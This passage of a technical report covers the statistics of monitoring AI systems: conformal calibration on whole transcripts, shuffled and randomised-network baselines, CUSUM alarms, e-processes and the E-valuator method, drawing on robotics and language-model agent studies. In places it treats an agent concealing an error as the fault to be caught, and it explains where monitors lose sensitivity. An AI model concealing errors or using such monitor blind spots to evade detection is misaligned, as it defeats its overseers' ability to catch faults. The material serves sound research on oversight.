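In the table, "measured" means one of the studies above observed the effect, and "reasoned" means the effect follows from the mechanism or the arithmetic but still needs a direct test on monitoring data.

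| Assumption | Mechanism that breaks it | Test affected | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier output does not affect later scores | Repetition makes further repetition more likely (measured) | Longest run, highest-scoring segment | Too many alarms (reasoned) |
| Earlier output does not affect later scores | Repeated tokens have nearly the same activations (measured) | Highest single score | Slightly too few alarms (reasoned) |
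| High-scoring words are evenly spread | Words and subjects recur in bursts (measured in human text) | Repeated mentions of a word | Too many alarms (measured for names, reasoned for monitors) |
| High-scoring words are evenly spread | Words and subjects recur in bursts (measured in human text) | Fixed windows, highest-scoring segment | Too many alarms (reasoned) |
| Highs have no regular spacing | Formatted text repeats at fixed intervals (measured, but weak evidence that it is common) | Fixed windows | Too few alarms (reasoned) |
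| Scores behave the same at every position | Activations change as the context grows (measured for activations, not probe scores) | Lasting change, highest-scoring segment | Too many alarms overall, but missed faults where scores are normally low (reasoned) |
| Transcripts are separate trials | Transcripts share prompts, templates and users (measured in evaluations) | Comparison of averages, number of alarms | Too many significant results (measured for standard errors, reasoned for alarms) |
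| Transcripts are separate trials | Transcripts share prompts, templates and users (measured in evaluations) | Most extreme transcript, with a Bonferroni correction | Too few alarms (reasoned) |
| Monitors make independent errors | Models make the same mistakes (measured for multiple-choice answers) | Agreement between monitors | Too many false alarms and more shared misses than expected (reasoned) |
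| Scores depend only on the text and the model | Batch size changes the rounding (measured for outputs) | Reruns, scores close to a threshold | No consistent direction (reasoned) |
| The model stays the same | Updates change its text and activations (reasoned) | Any test with an old threshold | Too many or too few alarms (reasoned) |
| Agents do not affect one another | Agents exchange messages and files (measured) | Pooled scores | Too many alarms (reasoned) |
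| Agents do not affect one another | Agents exchange messages and files (measured) | Comparison of one agent with the rest | Too few alarms (reasoned) |

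## Building a reference distribution from whole transcripts, shuffled data and randomised networks

Loops, bursts of related words and drifting scores all create dependence inside a transcript, and no simple formula covers them all. An analyst with enough ordinary transcripts can instead run the complete search on each one, keep its most extreme result, and see where the new transcript's most extreme result ranks among them. Each transcript then counts as a single observation, so the dependence between its tokens no longer matters.

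### Ranking whole transcripts

Suppose the calibration set contains n transcripts that the analyst believes to be ordinary. For each one, the analyst computes the same statistic, such as the highest segment score across all probes and layers. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the p-value of a new observation, here a transcript, by the formula that DeepScan uses for single activations:

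(1 + number of calibration transcripts with a statistic at least as high) / (n + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Because the statistic includes the search, this p-value is global, covering everything the analyst searched within the transcript.

The p-value is valid if the transcripts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Suppose an analyst adds an ordinary new transcript to 999 calibration transcripts. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its p-value is 5% or lower only if it ranks in the top 50, which happens 5% of the time. Ties can only raise the p-value, because the formula counts a tied transcript as at least as high. The same reasoning works at any other level, so an ordinary transcript has, for example, at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 1% or lower.

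This argument holds however the tokens within a transcript depend on each other, so the analyst does not need to know how often one high token follows another. In the earlier example, this happens 60% of the time. If the best segment in a new transcript of this kind scores 34, the formula for independent tokens gives a p-value of about 1.5 in 10 quadrillion. But about 8 in 999 ordinary transcripts of this kind would score at least 34, so the conformal p-value would be about 0.9%.

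The scoring rule has to stay fixed. If the analyst trained the probe on the calibration transcripts, the probe would probably give them unusually low scores, and new ordinary transcripts would look extreme by comparison. Choosing a layer after seeing the new transcript's scores would also break the symmetry between the new and calibration transcripts. The probe's quality affects only how many faults the test finds.

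In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) compute a p-value for each step of a language-model agent's task to label the step as successful or failing. This suits their aim of finding where a task goes wrong, but their bound on false alarms applies to each step separately, not to the whole task.

### The smallest possible p-value

Like DeepScan's p-values, conformal p-values have a minimum, which is 1/(n + 1) for n calibration transcripts. With 999 transcripts, the minimum is 0.1%. A p-value of one in a million requires 999,999 transcripts, or about 100 billion tokens if each transcript has 100,000 tokens.

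The floor on p-values matters when a company monitors many transcripts. To scan 1,000 transcripts a day with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.005% for each alarm, and therefore at least 19,999 calibration transcripts. Fitting a curve to the tail can give smaller p-values, but it requires an assumption about the tail's shape. The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe can replace the counts with a smooth curve for this purpose, but they warn that the result is no longer conformal and has no guarantee for finite samples.

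Even above the floor, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have collected. An operator usually collects one set and uses it for months. With 99 calibration transcripts and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, about 90% of sets give an actual rate between about 2% and 9%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that protects against an unlucky set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The correction makes the p-values larger, so the test misses more faults.

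### False alarm rates in robot studies

Several robotics groups used this kind of calibration in 2026. Their monitors score every step of a robot's attempt at a task and raise an alarm if any score crosses a threshold. Whether the alarm goes off depends only on the attempt's highest score, so the groups calibrated the threshold on the highest score from each successful attempt.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, studied a remote-controlled, two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They trained a model on successful attempts to predict what the robot's cameras and sensors would record next, and used the model's uncertainty as the score. They set aside 14 more successful attempts and split them at random 32 times, each time using seven to set the threshold and seven to test it. At a nominal false alarm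 rate of 15%, the monitor wrongly flagged about 12% of successful attempts, give or take 17 percentage points, and caught 95% of failures.

The 12% is less informative than it looks because the rule's false alarm rate over many random splits is at most 12.5%, whatever the score measures. With seven calibration attempts, the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/8, so a rule with a 15% limit can flag only attempts that score higher than all seven.

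Some of the other scores did much worse. The false alarm rate was about 35% for a measure of how smoothly the robot moved and about 45% for purely random scores. Ward and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the small number of attempts. This explains why results varied between splits, but random splitting makes the two halves exchangeable, so the average false alarm rate should have been close to the nominal rate even for random scores. The thresholds for those scores were probably not set by simple ranking.

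Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give a better idea of what happens when the task changes. They trained a probe to predict failures from the activations of models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their calibration method tries to certify a threshold that meets targets for both the maximum false alarm rate and the minimum early detection rate. Both targets held in every repetition where the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of repetitions for earlier monitors. On tasks missing from the calibration set, the false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified repetitions, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier monitors.

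These percentages measure how often the false alarm rate stayed within its limit, not the rate itself. They still suggest that the main danger for transcript-level calibration is a new kind of task, because steps also depended on each other in the familiar tasks.

A single threshold for the whole attempt can also miss faults. If scores normally rise while the robot grasps an object, the threshold has to be high enough for that phase and may be too high to catch faults in easier ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the plain maximum simple but conservative, and offers an alternative that subtracts the usual score at each moment before taking the maximum. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the usual scores from one group of successful attempts and sets the width of the allowed band with another. *Foresight* (2026)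 uses the same attempts for both, which makes the threshold slightly too low because those attempts fit their own average slightly better than a new attempt would.

Leaving out the "+ 1" terms has a similar effect when the calibration set is small. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves them out and therefore describes its false alarm rate as approximate.

### Shuffled, shifted and simulated records

An analyst who has few ordinary transcripts can generate artificial ones, compute the statistic on B of them, and use the same formula with B in place of n. A computer can generate millions, so the floor on the p-value is rarely a problem. But each method of generating transcripts preserves only some features of ordinary text, and a small p-value may just mean that the transcript being tested has a feature the method destroyed.

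| Method | Preserves | Destroys | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens' scores | The number of high scores | All order | The scores come in random order |
| Shuffle blocks of scores | The number of high scores and the order within each block | The order of the blocks | The blocks come in random order |
| Shift the scores in a circle against a set of labels | The order of the scores and of the labels | The alignment between them | The scores are unrelated to the labels |
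| Simulate from a fitted Markov chain | The share of highs and the chance that one high follows another | Longer memory, loops and changes of subject | Each mark depends only on the previous one |

**Token shuffling** is the easiest method and usually the least useful for finding unusual stretches. In the chain where one high score follows another 60% of the time, the longest run is typically about 19 tokens, but in a shuffled copy it is about 7, so almost every ordinary transcript would get the lowest possible p-value. The test would correctly show that high scores clump together, but they also do so in ordinary text.

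**Block shuffling** keeps some of this clumping. The analyst cuts the transcript into blocks of equal length and puts them in random order. If the blocks are 1,000 tokens long, a suspicious run of 25 highs lies within one block about 98% of the time. Every shuffled copy then contains the same run, so the p-value is 1. Shorter blocks would break up the run, but also the long runs that ordinary transcripts contain.

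Block shuffling is better suited to long, mild faults. Blocks of 20 tokens reproduce about 93% of the variance in the number of high scores in long windows of the same chain, and they are short enough to scatter a fault lasting 5,000 tokens. But if ordinary scores rise and fall over thousands of tokens, the shuffle destroys that pattern too, and ordinary transcripts will look unusual.

**Circular shifting** requires a second record, such as an annotator's labels. The analyst moves all the scores along by a random distance and wraps the end round to the beginning. Suppose an annotator marks a 1,000-token passage in which an agent conceals an error, and 260 of its tokens score high instead of the expected 200. Shuffling tokens would give this a chance of a few in a million. Shifting the scores keeps their clumps intact and typically gives about 0.5% for the chain with memory.

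A shift hardly changes the longest run or the best segment, so it cannot test whether a stretch is unusual in itself. It can also mislead when both records change over time. If scores usually rise towards the end of a transcript and agents usually conceal errors near the end, high scores will coincide with concealment even if the probe does not detect it.

**Markov simulation** can test the longest run or the best segment directly. The analyst should estimate the chain from other transcripts, because a fault in the transcript being tested would make high scores look more persistent and partly mask the fault. The p-value's accuracy depends on the model, and the threshold from a Markov chain can be far too low if runs become more likely to continue the longer they last.

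### Randomised networks

A probe can also produce a striking result about the network itself, such as that one layer's activations predict whether a film review is positive. Ordinary transcripts do not provide a reference for that kind of claim. One solution is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and repeat the whole analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper published in December 2025 and since revised, recommends this comparison. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods that did not correct for the number of places tested found places in its brain that appeared to respond to emotion.

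The paper reproduces the effect with a randomised version of the language model BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main directions in which these averages varied. They then tested whether the position along each direction correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 5%, even though the network had learned nothing. A simple probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance.

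The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. They do not expect the individual correlations, which are weak, to remain significant after correction, and they call this the easy case. In harder cases, an effect is far too large to be chance but is no larger than in a random network. This can happen because a random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. A correction for multiple comparisons cannot remove such an effect, because the information is in the activations even though training did not put it there.

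To test for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies. They ranked the real network among the copies with the same formula, so the floor is about 1%. The results differed between three tasks:

- **Sentiment.** On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.
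- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks at distinguishing nouns, verbs and so on. The effects were also much smaller than in a comparison with guessing.
- **Geography.** Probes on the small language model Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of named places. The model's initial word vectors already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

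Some learned structure therefore remains after the comparison, but less than a comparison with guessing suggests. Despite the sentiment result, BERT may still represent sentiment, since a probe on averaged activations could be too crude to show the difference.

As with shuffling, the choice of what to randomise determines which hypothesis is tested. In the geography test, the researchers kept the word vectors and randomised only the later layers, so the test measured what those layers added. Shuffling the sentiment labels instead would test whether the activations contain any information about sentiment, and a random network could pass that test.

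Randomised networks can help explain an alarm, but they can't be used to tell whether a transcript is unusual. Suppose a deception probe flags a passage, and probes trained the same way on randomised networks flag it just as strongly. The words in the passage are then enough to explain the alarm, so the alarm provides little evidence about anything the model learned. The comparison doesn't require retraining the model, and 20 randomised copies are enough for a p-value just below 5%.

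### Faults in the calibration set

Nobody can check thousands of calibration transcripts in detail, so some may contain the fault that the monitor is meant to detect. Such transcripts make the test less sensitive but do not cause extra false alarms. Suppose 10 of 999 calibration transcripts contain the fault and score at least as high as a new transcript that also has it. The new transcript's p-value is then at least 1.1%, so a monitor with a 1% threshold will not flag it.

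An analyst who knows an upper limit on the share of faulty records can work out how much those records could affect the p-value. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* that subtracting this limit from the calculated p-value gives a lower bound on the true one. With a limit of 1%, the 1.1% above could correspond to a true p-value as low as 0.1%. The 0.1% is a best case, so the analyst cannot use it as a threshold.

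Deleting the highest-scoring calibration transcripts can cause more false alarms. If the top 10 of 999 were ordinary, deleting them would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.9%. The analyst should decide which transcripts to remove without looking at the scores, for example by having reviewers read a random sample.

### Different lengths and tasks

Long transcripts are not exchangeable with short ones because they have more chances to produce a false alarm. The guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore covers only new attempts up to a set maximum length.

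The transcripts can differ in length. If new transcripts have the same mix of lengths and tasks as the calibration set, the overall false alarm rate will be correct. But most of the false alarms will come from the longest transcripts and the tasks that ordinarily score highest, and the monitor will be less sensitive than it could be on the rest.

The analyst can avoid this by comparing each transcript only with others of similar length and on the same task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for tasks, with a separate threshold for each. However, smaller comparison groups raise the smallest possible p-value. Dividing 10,000 calibration transcripts equally among ten tasks and five ranges of length leaves 200 in each group, which raises the minimum from 0.01% to 0.5%.

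A less demanding way to account for length is to rank the length-adjusted score from the segment test, λS − ln(Kn), where n is the transcript's length. Even if the estimates of λ and K are poor, ranking keeps the overall false alarm rate correct for the same mix of transcripts.

Matching by length can also hide a fault that makes transcripts longer. An agent stuck in a loop may take three times as many steps as usual, and matching would compare it only with other long attempts. If length is a warning sign, the analyst should test it separately.

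Neither method helps if the calibration transcripts come from only a few users. A thousand transcripts from ten people do not show how much an eleventh person's scores might differ. Treating each user as the unit is better than treating each transcript as one, but with ten users the p-value cannot be lower than 1/11.

### Changing traffic

If the mix of tasks changes after calibration, weighting can correct for this by giving more influence to calibration transcripts of types that have become more common. Hennhöfer and colleagues define each transcript's weight as the frequency of its type in current traffic divided by that type's frequency in the calibration set.

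Suppose the calibration set contains 900 conversations and 100 coding tasks, but coding now makes up half of all traffic. Each conversation gets a weight of 0.56 and each coding task a weight of 5. Two of the conversations and eight of the coding tasks score at least as high as a new coding transcript. To calculate the weighted p-value, we replace each count in the formula with the sum of the corresponding weights, including the new transcript's own.

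| Method | p-value | Smallest possible p-value for a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Weighting | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Matching by task | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Plain ranking would be correct if the traffic had not changed. Weighting controls the false alarm rate across the current mix of traffic, while matching controls it among coding tasks alone. The analyst has to choose one method before computing any p-values, because computing all three and reporting the smallest would be another search for an extreme result.

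Weighting uses the data less efficiently because a few transcripts have most of the influence. By a standard measure, the 1,000 weighted transcripts in this example are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. In practice the analyst also has to estimate the weights, so the false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed.

The method assumes that the mix of transcript types has changed but the distribution of scores within each type has not. It cannot correct for a type of task absent from the calibration set. It would also fail after a model update that changed the scores within every type. In that case, the only safe option is to collect new calibration transcripts.

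If the change is gradual, the analyst can give more weight to recent records. Martinez Gil and colleagues study this for industrial signals, with weights between 0 and 1. They give an upper limit on the false alarm rate at a nominal rate of α:

α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (W + 1)

Here wᵢ is the weight of old record i and W is the sum of the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new record swapped places with old record i. It is zero if the records are exchangeable. Lower weights for dissimilar records reduce the second term, but they also raise the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/(W + 1). If each record weighs 1% less than the one after it, W cannot exceed 100, so no p-value can fall below about 1%, however many old records the company keeps.

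## Monitoring without a fixed end

Ranking whole transcripts works only if they end. A monitor on a live service may run for months and must check after every token or action whether to raise an alarm. Its false alarm rate depends on how often it checks and how long it runs.

### Why repeated tests eventually raise an alarm

Suppose an analyst raises an alarm whenever the share of high tokens so far is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the expected 20%. A single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the analyst repeats the test after each equal-sized batch of new tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

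The chance of a false alarm rises slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it never stops rising. Each time the record doubles, half of its tokens are new, and they have roughly the same chance of pushing the total past the limit as in earlier doublings. If monitoring never ends, the record doubles infinitely many times, so a false alarm is certain.

A rolling test, which uses only the latest window of data, raises a false alarm sooner because its window soon holds entirely new data. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling whether an AI system or the model that grades it has changed, calls a repeated rolling test at the 5% level the industry standard. On streams with no change, this test raised false alarms in 75% of streams for one dataset and 67% for another. An e-process, which allows for repeated checks, did so in 3%. With 60 streams per dataset, 3% is about two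 streams, so the true rate could be above 10%, but the difference from the rolling test is far too large to be chance.

An operator who wants to keep checking indefinitely must either limit the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, or accept that false alarms will happen and require a long average time between them.

### The average time between false alarms

The running total W from the segment test (+1 for a high, −1 for a low, never below zero) can serve as a live alarm, called CUSUM (cumulative sum). The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, and W then restarts from zero.

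If tokens are independent, W climbs from zero to y about 0.45 × 4⁻ʸ times per ordinary token, so false alarms are about 4ʸ/0.45 tokens apart on average. The table compares this interval with the average delay in detecting a fault.

| Threshold | Ordinary tokens per false alarm | Delay if 80% of tokens are high | Delay if 60% are high | Delay if 40% are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 million | 16 tokens | 40 tokens | 800 tokens |
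| 17 | 38 billion | 28 tokens | 75 tokens | 15,000 tokens |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 17 delays the detection of a strong fault by only 12 tokens. For the mildest fault, the delay becomes so long that the fault would probably end before the alarm. W falls on average even during that fault, so it can reach the threshold only through a chance run of increases.

A false alarm can come early even when the average wait for one is long, because the waiting time is roughly exponential. With a threshold of 10, the alarm sounds in 4% of ordinary 100,000-token transcripts. A service that processes a billion tokens a day would get about 430 false alarms a day at this threshold, but only about one every 38 days at a threshold of 17.

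According to *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), CUSUM is the best choice when the scores are log-likelihood ratios and the analyst knows their distribution before and after the change. In that case, no other alarm with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. Scores of +1 and −1 meet this condition for a fault that raises the share of highs from 20% to 80%.

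These averages depend heavily on successive values being independent. If a high value is followed by another 60% of the time, an alarm with a threshold of 10 sounds about once every 770 ordinary tokens. The threshold has to rise to 30 to bring the average back above 2 million tokens between alarms.

Shin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm that does not require independence. Suppose a new gambler arrives at every token with one dollar and bets, at odds that are fair under the reference model, that a fault has just begun. Fair bets neither gain nor lose money on average, so after t tokens the gamblers together hold t dollars on average. If the alarm sounds when their total reaches 1/α dollars, then on average at least 1/α gamblers must have arrived by then, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α tokens.

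In the transcript, a high multiplies a gambler's money by 4 and a low divides it by 4. When W is above zero, the richest gambler holds 4ᵂ dollars. A CUSUM alarm set at 10 therefore goes off after an average of at least 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, ordinary tokens. For independent tokens, the true average is 2.3 million, about twice this general lower bound.

### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

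Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm needs only one gambler, who starts at the first token. The theory uses three definitions:

- An **e-value** is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the reference model. Larger values are stronger evidence against the model.
- A **test martingale** is a running e-value that starts at 1. At every step, its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value.
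- An **e-process** is never negative and averages at most 1 whenever the analyst stops, provided that the decision to stop uses only the data seen so far. Every test martingale is an e-process.

Ville's inequality gives the alarm threshold for an e-process E:

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the analyst stops when E first reaches 1/α or at token n, whichever comes first. The average value of E at that point, across ordinary records, is at most 1. Each record that reached the threshold contributes at least 1/α to this average before dividing by the number of records, and no record contributes less than zero, so the share that reached the threshold cannot exceed α. This holds for every n, and therefore however long the monitoring continues. For example, an alarm set at E = 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding on an ordinary record.

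*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same property for audits in which the auditor chooses the tests and the stopping time as the audit proceeds.

The natural e-process is a likelihood ratio. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, build it from predictions of one item at a time. At each token, the analyst calculates the probability of the observed mark given all the earlier marks, first assuming a fault and then under the reference model. The analyst divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the running value by the result. The table shows this calculation for a fault in which 80% of tokens are high. Under the model with memory, the probability of a high token is 0.6 after a high token and 0.1 after a low one. The token before the sequence was low.

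| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | L | H | H | L | H | H | H |
| Ratio for independent tokens | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Ratio for tokens with memory | 0.22 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 16.9 |

With a threshold of 20, the ratio for independent tokens raises an alarm at token 7, while the ratio for tokens with memory does not. Each ratio is valid if its own reference model is correct. In the ratio with memory, after a high token, another high multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.6 and a low multiplies it by 0.2/0.4. The average multiplier under the reference model is 0.6 × (0.8/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.2/0.4) = 1. The reference probabilities always cancel, so the ratio remains valid when tokens depend on one another, as long as the reference model gives the correct probability after every possible history.

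An incorrect model can quickly produce false alarms. If tokens depend on earlier ones but the analyst assumes independence, the average multiplier after a high is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 2.5, so the gambler's wealth grows even on ordinary text.

Correct conditional probabilities are much harder to obtain than a correct overall share of highs, because they must account for loops, bursts of related words and changes of subject. Watermark scores in unmarked text meet the condition if repeats count only once, but probe scores have no such guarantee. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that monitors of language models should look for changes in the conditional distribution given the past.

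Where such a model exists, an operator scanning 1,000 transcripts a day can keep the 5% limit by raising the e-process threshold from 20 to 20,000, whereas ranking would require 19,999 calibration transcripts. The higher threshold adds little delay. Polson and colleagues show that the average detection time is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the log-likelihood ratio's average growth per item. For the strong fault, detection time rises from about 4 tokens to about 12.

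### Faults that begin late

The gambler who starts at the first token steadily loses money on ordinary text. After 1,000 ordinary tokens, this gambler typically holds about 4⁻⁶⁰⁰ dollars, and it would take another 1,000 tokens of a strong fault to bring this back to one dollar.

Shin and colleagues solve this by dividing one dollar among gamblers who start at different times. For example, the gambler who starts at token j could receive 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars. These shares add up to one dollar, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. Later gamblers start with less, so later faults take longer to detect. With a threshold of 20, the monitor detects a strong fault after roughly 30 tokens if the fault starts at token 100,000, and after roughly 50 if it starts at token one billion.

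CUSUM with a threshold of 17 takes about 28 tokens to detect a fault, no matter when the fault begins, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. This may suit a live service with no planned end, because its staff can investigate an occasional false alarm. A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is more useful if an alarm permanently shuts something down. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also treats the two guarantees separately, for changes between distributions that the analyst cannot sort into ordinary and faulty in advance.

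### Learning the ratio from labelled attempts

Nobody knows the exact distribution of a verifier's scores for an AI agent. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled attempts. Its reference model is that the attempt will succeed. After action t, it calculates

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

where S₁ to Sₜ are the verifier's scores so far, p₀ is their probability density in failed attempts and p₁ is their density in successful ones.

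Because these densities would be hard to estimate directly, Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to estimate the chance of failure from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule, Mₜ equals the odds of failure given those scores, divided by the odds of failure before the attempt began. If 40% of attempts fail, the initial odds are 0.67. If the classifier estimates an 80% chance of failure after three actions, the odds are 4 and Mₜ is 6.

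If M were computed from the true densities, it would be a test martingale, and an alarm threshold of 1/α would keep the false alarm probability at or below α without calibration. Estimated ratios lose this guarantee because the classifiers for consecutive steps need not agree, so the average ratio can rise above 1 in successful attempts.

The loss occurs in practice. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested E-valuator's ratio with the theoretical threshold on maths solutions by a Mistral model, and it exceeded its false alarm limit at both the 5% and 10% levels. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, used a similar process with estimated averages to decide when a language model could stop writing. It stopped too early 12.4% of the time against a target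 of 10%, and 8.3% of the time after they deliberately overestimated the variability. This is weaker evidence because they counted a stop as premature if the answer was incomplete or later changed, which is not quite the error their theorem limits.

E-valuator therefore sets its threshold by calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues use half of the labelled attempts to train the classifiers. For each successful attempt in the other half, they record the highest value of M, much as the robotics groups did with their scores. They then choose one of these maxima as the threshold, high enough that the false alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. As with ranking, new attempts must come from the same distribution as the calibration attempts.

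This guarantee requires a minimum number n of successful calibration attempts. Even the highest maximum is too low a threshold if all n fall below the level that a share α of successful attempts would exceed. This happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be at most δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With both α and δ at 5%, the minimum set size is 59. With α at 0.1% and δ at 5%, it is 2,995. With a set of the minimum size, the monitor has to use the highest maximum as its threshold, so it will miss more failures than it would with a larger set. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues gave 90% of the total error allowance to α and 10% to δ. For a total of 5%, this split raises the minimum to 116.

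### Results for E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on three sets of maths problems and three sets of general or medical questions. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to rate reasoning steps. They used 20% of each dataset for calibration and repeated the split 50 times.

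E-valuator's average false alarm rate stayed within the limit on all six datasets. The table shows the results for HotpotQA, a set of general questions, with a limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

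The last two rows do not show how much the ratio itself helps, because the calibrated verifier score's false alarm rate was much further below the limit. Perhaps Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the same few probabilities so often that no threshold produced a false alarm rate closer to 40%. A 40% limit is much too high for most safety alarms, though it may suit an operator who wants to stop failing attempts early.

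Stopping attempts early with E-valuator cut token use on the MATH dataset to 84% of the original, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped attempts would have succeeded.

Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score, using maths solutions and harmful conversations. The threshold caught about as many failures as E-valuator, though E-valuator caught more on one set of harmful conversations and the threshold caught more on another. The threshold also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a faulty maths solution.

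This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that E-valuator usually stopped failing attempts sooner. Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only for the failures that a monitor caught. A monitor that catches more failures near the end looks slower on this measure, even though it stops attempts that another monitor would let finish. The studies also used different verifiers, so neither shows which method is faster in general.

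The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a trained verifier caught more than 90% of the Mistral model's wrong solutions, while monitors that used the model's own token probabilities caught about 50%. A score can also rank records well without being useful as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on agents in which scores that ranked well did not produce actionable first alerts at low false alarm rates.

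An operator who cares more about missed failures can calibrate the simple threshold on failed attempts instead. Schirmer and colleagues showed that this controls the share of failures missed, but the false alarm rate was high when they allowed few misses.

### Allowing a range of reference models

If the reference model is uncertain, an alternative to calibration is to specify a range of probabilities at each step and accept only bets that are fair under every probability in that range. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for systems that move between a finite number of states.

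In the main example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The reference model allows a move to the right to succeed between 65% and 85% of the time, but a wind that the model omits raises the true rate to 95%. One possible bet multiplies the monitor's money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Under the reference model, the average multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so Ville's inequality applies. With the wind, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.045 per step on average, and the money reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 67 moves to the right.

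A more aggressive bet multiplies the money by 1/0.85 after a success and loses all of it after a failure. Its average multiplier with the wind is 1.12, but the first failure leaves the monitor nothing to bet with. A monitor should therefore maximise the average logarithm of its money.

The monitor is not given information about the wind, so it has to learn which bets work. In a version where the agent usually tries to move left, an ideal monitor given the true probabilities needed about 130 steps. A monitor that learned each cell's probabilities separately needed about 2,100, although the wind was the same everywhere. One that used the cells' coordinates to combine evidence across the line needed about 350. Learning affects only the delay, because every bet is fair before the next outcome arrives.

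Kurečka and colleagues then tested general-purpose monitors on simulated systems, none of which was a language model, in runs of up to 10,000 steps. In all 148 cases where the reference model was correct, the false alarm rate was below the 5% limit. Their new monitor, which averages many betting strategies, missed 5.0% of the mismatches large enough for an ideal monitor to detect. A monitor based on how well the model's predictions scored missed 15.8% of them, and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

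Applying the method to a probe would require a range for the chance of a high token after every possible history. A wider range is more likely to contain the true chance but makes faults harder to detect. Suppose a fault raises the share of high tokens to 40%. If the reference model fixes the ordinary chance at exactly 20%, the best bet reaches 20 after about 29 tokens on average. If the model allows anything from 15% to 25%, the best bet takes about 55 tokens. If the model allows up to 40%, no fair bet gains money in the long run, so waiting longer will not help.

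## From a small p-value to a claim about the system

An operator who finds a significant stretch usually wants to conclude something about the system, for example that the model was concealing an error. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The stretch is improbable under the reference model.
2. The reference model describes ordinary operation.
3. The proposed cause makes the stretch more probable than its rivals do.

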